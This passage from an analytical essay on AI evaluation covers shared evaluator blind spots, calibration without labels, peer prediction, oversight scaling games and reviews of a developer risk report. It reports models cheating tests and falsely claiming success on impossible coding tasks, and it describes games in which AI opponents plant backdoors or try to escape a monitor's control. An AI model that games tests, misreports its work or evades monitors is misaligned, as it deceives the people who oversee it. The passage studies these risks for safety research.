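Mahran's theory of pooled evaluators also describes shared blind spots more precisely. In this theory, a cell is a group of outputs that an evaluator can't tell apart. The reviewer with ten minutes tries only everyday coin sets and amounts, so the three faulty coin programs and a correct one look the same to this reviewer and belong to one cell.

An evaluator has to give every output in a cell the same verdict, so if a cell contains both good and bad programs, some of those verdicts must be wrong. The evaluator either accepts the bad programs or rejects the good ones. A stricter standard can't fix this, because the evaluator would apply it equally to programs that look identical to it.

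A pass therefore means only that the output is in a cell the evaluator passes, and that cell may also contain bad outputs. Asking the evaluator how sure it is doesn't help, because its answer will be the same for every output in the cell. Mahran concludes that an evaluator can't discover its blind spots by examining outputs from the same cell one at a time. Examining two together can help, because the pair counts as a new input. For example, a reviewer who ran two coin programs on the same set of thousands of amounts might see that they sometimes give different answers.

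Pooling evaluators can split these cells, as the coin example shows:

| Evaluator | Programs it can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Reviewer with ten minutes | All four |
| Expert with a week | The correct program and the one that crashes on large amounts |
| Full test suite | The correct program and the one that mishandles impossible amounts |
| Expert and suite together | None |

The reviewer would add nothing to the expert and the suite. According to Mahran, adding an evaluator makes a group more discerning only if the new evaluator can tell apart two outputs that the group could not. Running the same AI judge repeatedly does not do this, nor does adding a second judge that notices exactly the same differences.

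One kind of shared blind spot is then a cell of the whole group that contains both good and bad outputs. The theory doesn't cover another kind, in which evaluators can see the difference between two outputs but all draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The theory is also hard to apply to AI judges. Any way an input could affect the evaluator's behaviour counts as perception. A language model that can copy its input word for word therefore counts as able to tell all inputs apart, however little it understands, and none of its cells contains more than one output. Mahran acknowledges this. The theory sets no limit on how good such a model's verdicts could be, and the model's actual blind spots come from how it uses the differences between inputs.

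### A limit on estimates without labels

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what anyone can learn about a model without labels (known correct answers). The theorem concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between the two. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.

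The theorem covers any method that uses the questions, the model's answers and confidence, and anything else computed from the model, but no labels. In the worst case, the method's expected error in estimating the calibration error is at least

min(L, 1) / 2

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. When L is 1 or more, this is half of the whole scale, and extra data or computing power doesn't reduce it.

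To prove this, let g = min(L, 1) and imagine two worlds that differ only in which answers are correct. The calibration error is 0 in one world and g in the other. The method receives the same evidence in both, so it gives the same estimate, v. It is off by |v − 0| in the first world and |v − g| in the second. These two errors add up to at least g, so at least one of them is g/2 or more.

The published constant is too large for most models. The gap reaches 1 only if a model is completely confident and always wrong, or has no confidence and is always right. If a model always reports 80% confidence, the gap can't exceed 0.8, and the same argument gives an unavoidable worst-case error of 0.4. But whatever confidences a model reports, its calibration error would be at least 0.5 in at least one of two cases, when all its answers are right or when all are wrong. With L at 1 or more, the unavoidable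 worst-case error is therefore at least 0.25.

Wang applies the result to AI judges and to methods that check whether several sampled answers agree, and concludes that evaluation without labels provides no information about calibration. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem concerns the worst case, which includes worlds where correctness is unrelated to anything the model or judge has learned. In Wang's own tests on exam questions, three models' confidence predicted their accuracy fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but predicted the size of the calibration gap less well.

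The proof also requires both worlds to be possible, and sometimes one is logically impossible. If a model is 100% confident in both a claim and its denial, it must be right about exactly one of them. Its accuracy on the pair is therefore 50% and its calibration error is 0.5, and anyone can calculate both figures without a label. The theorem doesn't apply to consistency checks because the tester knows how the correct answers are related, even without knowing what they are.

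Looking inside the model helps less. Wang proves that it improves the estimate only if it narrows the possible patterns of miscalibration to a family that a few numbers can describe. Someone would still need labels to find those numbers.

### What assumptions cost

If three evaluators make errors independently, someone can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose they judge outputs as good or bad, and each is equally accurate on both kinds. Evaluators with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

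agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Three evaluators form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If each pair agrees on 82% of outputs, all three evaluators could be 90% accurate, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. They could also all be 10% accurate, so the method works only if we also assume that they do better than chance.

Independence is a much bigger assumption. Suppose the three evaluators always agree on 10% of the outputs, and on the rest each is independently right 90% of the time. Each pair then agrees on 83.8% of all outputs, and the equations give an accuracy of about 91%. This is correct if the 10% are easy outputs that everyone judges correctly. If all three evaluators misjudge them, the true accuracy is 81%. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so collecting more from the same evaluators would not reveal which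 is true.

Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies finding that leading AI models often make the same mistakes, so it is especially risky to assume that the errors of a panel of AI judges are independent. Unsupervised elicitation carries a similar risk when it favours labels that fit together, because a shared misconception can make wrong labels fit together too.

Peer prediction replaces independence with assumptions about what people know of one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, illustrates it with a question from the 1982 SAT, an American college admission test, about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The person who set the question chose the obvious answer, three, but the correct answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn.

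Someone who knows that the answer to a problem is four can probably guess that most people will say three, but those who say three are unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. In its simplest form, the method ranks Alice above Bob if she correctly predicts his answer and he fails to predict hers. An organiser who can't solve the problem could use this to find the people who can.

The method assumes that participants answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know. Without these assumptions, the ranking can be badly wrong. Someone with an eccentric theory that the answer is seven might also predict that everyone else will say three, and the method would rank them above everyone else. Participants could also predict other people's answers carefully but answer the question itself at random. Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and varied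 groups to make manipulation harder, but they call this a heuristic rather than a solution. Even if participants are honest, the method can't reveal an error they all share. If everyone thought the answer was three, they would all predict one another correctly, and nobody would rank above anyone else.

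## What it takes to extrapolate to the strongest evaluator

Nearly every experiment described so far tested an evaluator that somebody could check against something better. Applying the results to the best available evaluator requires a bridge premise, an assumption that this evaluator resembles the tested ones in a way that matters.

Claims of safety need bridge premises as much as claims of danger do. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass two simple tests, student reviewers accepted more of its wrong programs. The full test suite rejected those programs, but nobody had optimised them to pass it. From the reviewers' errors, one could infer that the best available evaluator would also accept more wrong programs if developers trained a model against it, or from the full suite's rejections, that a strong enough evaluator can withstand this kind of training. Both inferences go beyond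 the measurements, and developers who must decide whether to release a model can't avoid doing the same.

Four premises matter most in these arguments: that the cause of the known errors is also present in the strongest evaluator, that a measured trend continues, that the tested tasks resemble the ones nobody can test, and that optimisation also finds the strongest evaluator's errors.

### The same cause

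The reviewer with ten minutes approved the largest-coin-first program after trying only everyday sets of coins. An expert with a week would have time to try other sets, so the reviewer's mistake is only weak evidence that the expert would be fooled. Other causes of mistakes don't depend on how strong the evaluator is. For example, if developers train a model on any evaluator's verdicts, every bad output that the evaluator accepts gets the same reward as a good one.

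The best support for this premise would be an experiment that changes only the suspected cause and finds the same effect in evaluators of very different strength. The premise fails if the errors came from something the stronger evaluator lacks. In the reading study, for example, a bug had cut the stories short, so part of the measured effect came from a mistake that careful developers wouldn't repeat.

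### A trend that continues

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models get stronger. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape a company's control, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

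Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The researchers used the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general strength by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. They then fitted a line for each role in each game, showing how skill at the game rises with general strength. The full line is flat at first, because a very weak model can't play at all, then rises steadily, and levels off once models play perfectly. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game they used to test the idea.

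| Game | Overseers, as models get stronger | Opponents, as models get stronger | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improve | Hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improve faster than opponents | Improve | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve slowly | Improve faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Hardly change | 9.4% |

The estimates in the last column allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Adding steps narrows the gap between each model and its overseer but creates more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

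Suppose that one extra point of general strength adds one point of skill in both roles, and that the total gap is 400 points. In this example, extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer. If overseers and opponents of equal strength are evenly matched, a second step lowers oversight's success rate from 9.1% to 5.8%. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage at equal strength, a second step raises it from 50% to 58%, and a third lowers it to 56%.

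The four games differ greatly, but the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. A judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

All four estimates also depend on the trend continuing. The tested models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that they don't level off, but the counting game shows that such lines can.

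Backdoor Code shows another way for a trend to mislead. Stronger opponents won more often because they produced working flaws more often. Among the hidden flaws that worked, those from stronger opponents were no more likely to get past the overseer. Gains from producing more working flaws should run out once nearly every attempt works, and extending the trend beyond that point would exaggerate the danger. But future models might also learn to hide flaws better, in which case the trend could understate the danger.

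The premise gains support when a curve fitted to weaker models correctly predicts the results of stronger ones. Gao and colleagues' formula made a similar successful prediction for much larger amounts of best-of-n sampling. But such successes support the premise only over the range where someone can score the predictions.

Optimists also rely on trends. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has said that leading models become more aligned with every iteration. That may well be right, but the evidence comes from evaluators, and scores would also rise if models were just getting better at passing evaluations. The trend alone can't show which is happening. Leike does not think developers are ready to align systems smarter than people.

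### Tasks that resemble the untestable ones

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, makes the fullest case for trusting tests on easier tasks. He imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, and people can grade only the first two. Developers could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

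People reason this way about most things they can't check. Engineers break samples of steel and then trust the rest of the batch, including the beams that go into the building. Level 2 also resembles the level we can't check in one important respect, since the model never trained on grades from either.

The comparison with steel fails if the untested cases were selected for their ability to pass, or if the model can tell which problems people can grade and behaves differently on the others. Carlsmith accepts that the method doesn't work on an AI that deliberately manipulates the evidence about how it will generalise. Even an honest model could do well on level 2 because its training text included textbook solutions, which wouldn't exist for level 3.

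When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can still examine how it was produced. In Carlsmith's example, a reader who can't follow the claims in a string theory textbook can ask about the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. A manager whose checks catch only innocent mistakes may still be able to trust an employee's code, given good evidence that the employee isn't hiding bugs. For AI systems, such evidence would come from studying their behaviour in many situations and from tools that reveal what happens inside them. The best available evaluator can use all of this, though somebody would have to test those tools, too, on cases with known answers.

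Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can grade reliably. This includes work that aims to improve a number, and ordinary science, where people can find mistakes through experiments and mathematics and have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are harder to grade, because people can often check them only by thinking further. Parts of alignment research have the same problem. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems could first do a huge amount of the gradable work, including research on better ways to evaluate the rest.

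The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built in 2026 are a good test of the gradable part. Their agents developed methods for reducing bad behaviour on small models, and the methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The treated models nearly always did better than untreated ones in conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, even though the agents had not optimised for those conversations. For seven of the ten behaviours, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method scored higher every time. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

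These results support the premise because the benefit persisted when the researchers deliberately changed the size of the model and the kind of test. But each time, they had some way to score the outcome. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their agents also had nothing to optimise for when a failure was too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

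### Optimisation against the top evaluator

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think the most important judgments in alignment research are the kind that people get wrong systematically. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably say whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it a picture of one. The problem is fuzzy tasks where human judgment is biased, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a system's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely try. Random mistakes by reviewers would tend to cancel out over many examples, but a model trained on biased judgments learns the bias.

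Optimisation then changes which errors remain. Suppose a model's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 74 out of 100. Training on their verdicts discourages the errors they notice, so suppose the obvious errors fall to 8 and the subtle ones stay at 20. The reviewers now catch about 9 errors out of 28, so their catch rate has dropped from 74% to 33%, although their skill has not changed.

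The work in this example has still improved, because missed errors have fallen from 26 to about 19. It gets worse only if training also makes subtle errors more common, which can happen because reviewers' approval rewards those errors too.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect reviewers to miss AI systems' errors. The systems may make mistakes people don't make and therefore don't look for. They can produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually use concepts no person can follow. The researchers also cite tests in which models behaved worse when they couldn't do what was asked. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but the incentive to cheat or misreport would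 remain on tasks where people couldn't catch them.

The premise that optimisation also exploits the best available evaluator's errors is plausible but doesn't follow automatically. Developers usually train on a cheaper evaluator, and the errors that training encourages will get past the best one only if both evaluators share a blind spot. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the share of mistaken credits rose with a weak judge but not with a strong one, which gives some reason for hope.

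On the other hand, developers do put some selection pressure on their best evaluation. If they train ten versions of a model and release the one that scores highest on it, they select for the evaluation's mistakes as well as for quality. This selection is far weaker than training on millions of verdicts, but it grows every time a team fixes a model and evaluates it again. If reviewers held out of training also began to miss a larger share of errors, that would support the premise, while a steady catch rate under heavy training would count against it.

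### What a clean evaluation is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious hidden error, and the best available evaluator finds nothing wrong. Suppose also that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. Then

P(error given a clean result) = 0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

where m is the chance that the evaluator would miss the error if it existed.

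If the evaluator would catch such errors 90% of the time, m is 0.1 and the probability of an error falls from 20% to about 2.4%. If it would never catch them, m is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. The evaluator's report is the same in both cases. With the 33% catch rate from the previous example, the probability would be about 14%.

The 90% figure usually comes from weaker cases, such as planted errors or errors that other reviewers have already found. The bridge premises were supposed to establish whether it also applies to the serious hidden error.

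Developers can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose they think there is a 75% chance that the 90% figure carries over and a 25% chance that the evaluator is blind to this kind of error. The chance of a miss is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1, or 32.5%, and a clean result lowers the probability of an error from 20% to about 7.5%. That is about three times the probability they would get by assuming the 90% figure carries over.

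Repeating the evaluation doesn't help much, because the repeats may all share a blind spot. If the prior probability of an error is 20% and each evaluation independently has a 90% chance of catching it, ten clean results reduce the probability of an error to about 1 in 40 billion. But if there is a 25% chance that all the evaluations would miss the error because of a shared blind spot, the probability never falls below about 5.9%, however many come back clean.

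Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger in research. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new system is safe while all relying on one theory of how AI systems behave. Someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if every paper is correct given its assumptions. Such links can be hard to find because AI systems doing the research may share training data, human reviewers may share biases, and papers can depend on one another in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. Based on the calculation, it seems better to look for a different kind of evidence than to add an eleventh paper of the same kind.

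In Chen and colleagues' study, passing one of the checks was only weak evidence that a model's general abilities were intact. They rejected any method that significantly damaged those abilities, but this check tested instruction-following with only 200 prompts, so a method could pass despite a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. The reported methods all passed, yet scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that ability is unchanged. Although no single drop was large enough to fail the check, a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance.

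### Is the worry unfalsifiable?

A critic could object that nothing would count against the claim that the best evaluator misses serious errors. The claim looks right if evaluations find errors, and its defenders can say the errors are well hidden if evaluations find none.

This is partly right. Nobody could refute the claim that the best evaluator misses something, because that would require a method of detecting every error. It would also be a mistake to become more worried each time an evaluation comes back clean. In the calculation above, a clean result either lowered the probability of an error or left it unchanged. A clean result could raise that probability only if bad systems passed more often than good ones. A single missed error, discovered later, would refute the claim that the best evaluator misses nothing, but no result could confirm it.

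People who worry that the best evaluator would fail usually have an explanation that also predicts how weaker evaluators will do. If optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers don't notice them, reviewers should miss a larger share of errors after training than before. This should also happen with strong reviewers, at least when training is heavy enough. Experimenters can test this wherever they know the answers. In the results so far, the student reviewers and the weak AI judge did worse after training, but the strong AI judge did not.

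Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of stand-in task for tests like these. One is a task that experts find easy to supervise and non-experts find hard, as in sandwiching. The other is a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, so the experimenters know the result but the model can't. An AI system could receive the project's notes and code from halfway through and try to continue the work. The second kind doesn't need a better judge of unfinished research, because the outcome is already known. But it leaves out questions that research never settled, where judgment may be worst.

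They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them with AI help, and testing how well AI systems predict events that depend on one another. Any of these experiments could produce evidence against their argument, which would be much weaker if non-experts with AI help judged as well as experts, or if AI systems combined correlated evidence accurately.

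A pessimist who argues that the best evaluator is different from weaker ones gives up the premise that the same cause operates at every level, and so loses the main reason for expecting that evaluator to fail.

### A risk report and its reviewers

Developers already make judgments under these conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One supporting argument relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so it requires the newer models to resemble them. Others rely on experience with deliberately adversarial training, on how the company trained these models, and on its assessment of their alignment. The report also lists ways this reasoning could fail. For example, models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognise evaluations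 more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

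Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

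Jurkovic and colleagues doubted the catch rate in the calculation above, so a clean result couldn't reassure them much. They relied instead on the argument that a misaligned model can't cause a catastrophe if it isn't capable of one. This argument works even if the evaluator has been fooled, but it needs its own bridge premise, that the models weren't hiding abilities that the tests missed. That premise is probably easier to support than a claim about the models' motives, because people can try hard to draw out an ability and see whether it appears.

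The argument is also temporary, because a limit on capabilities protects people only until a more capable model arrives. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of the risk report with much greater access to private data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, developers will have less time to find a better test of alignment before limited capabilities stop being a reason for confidence.
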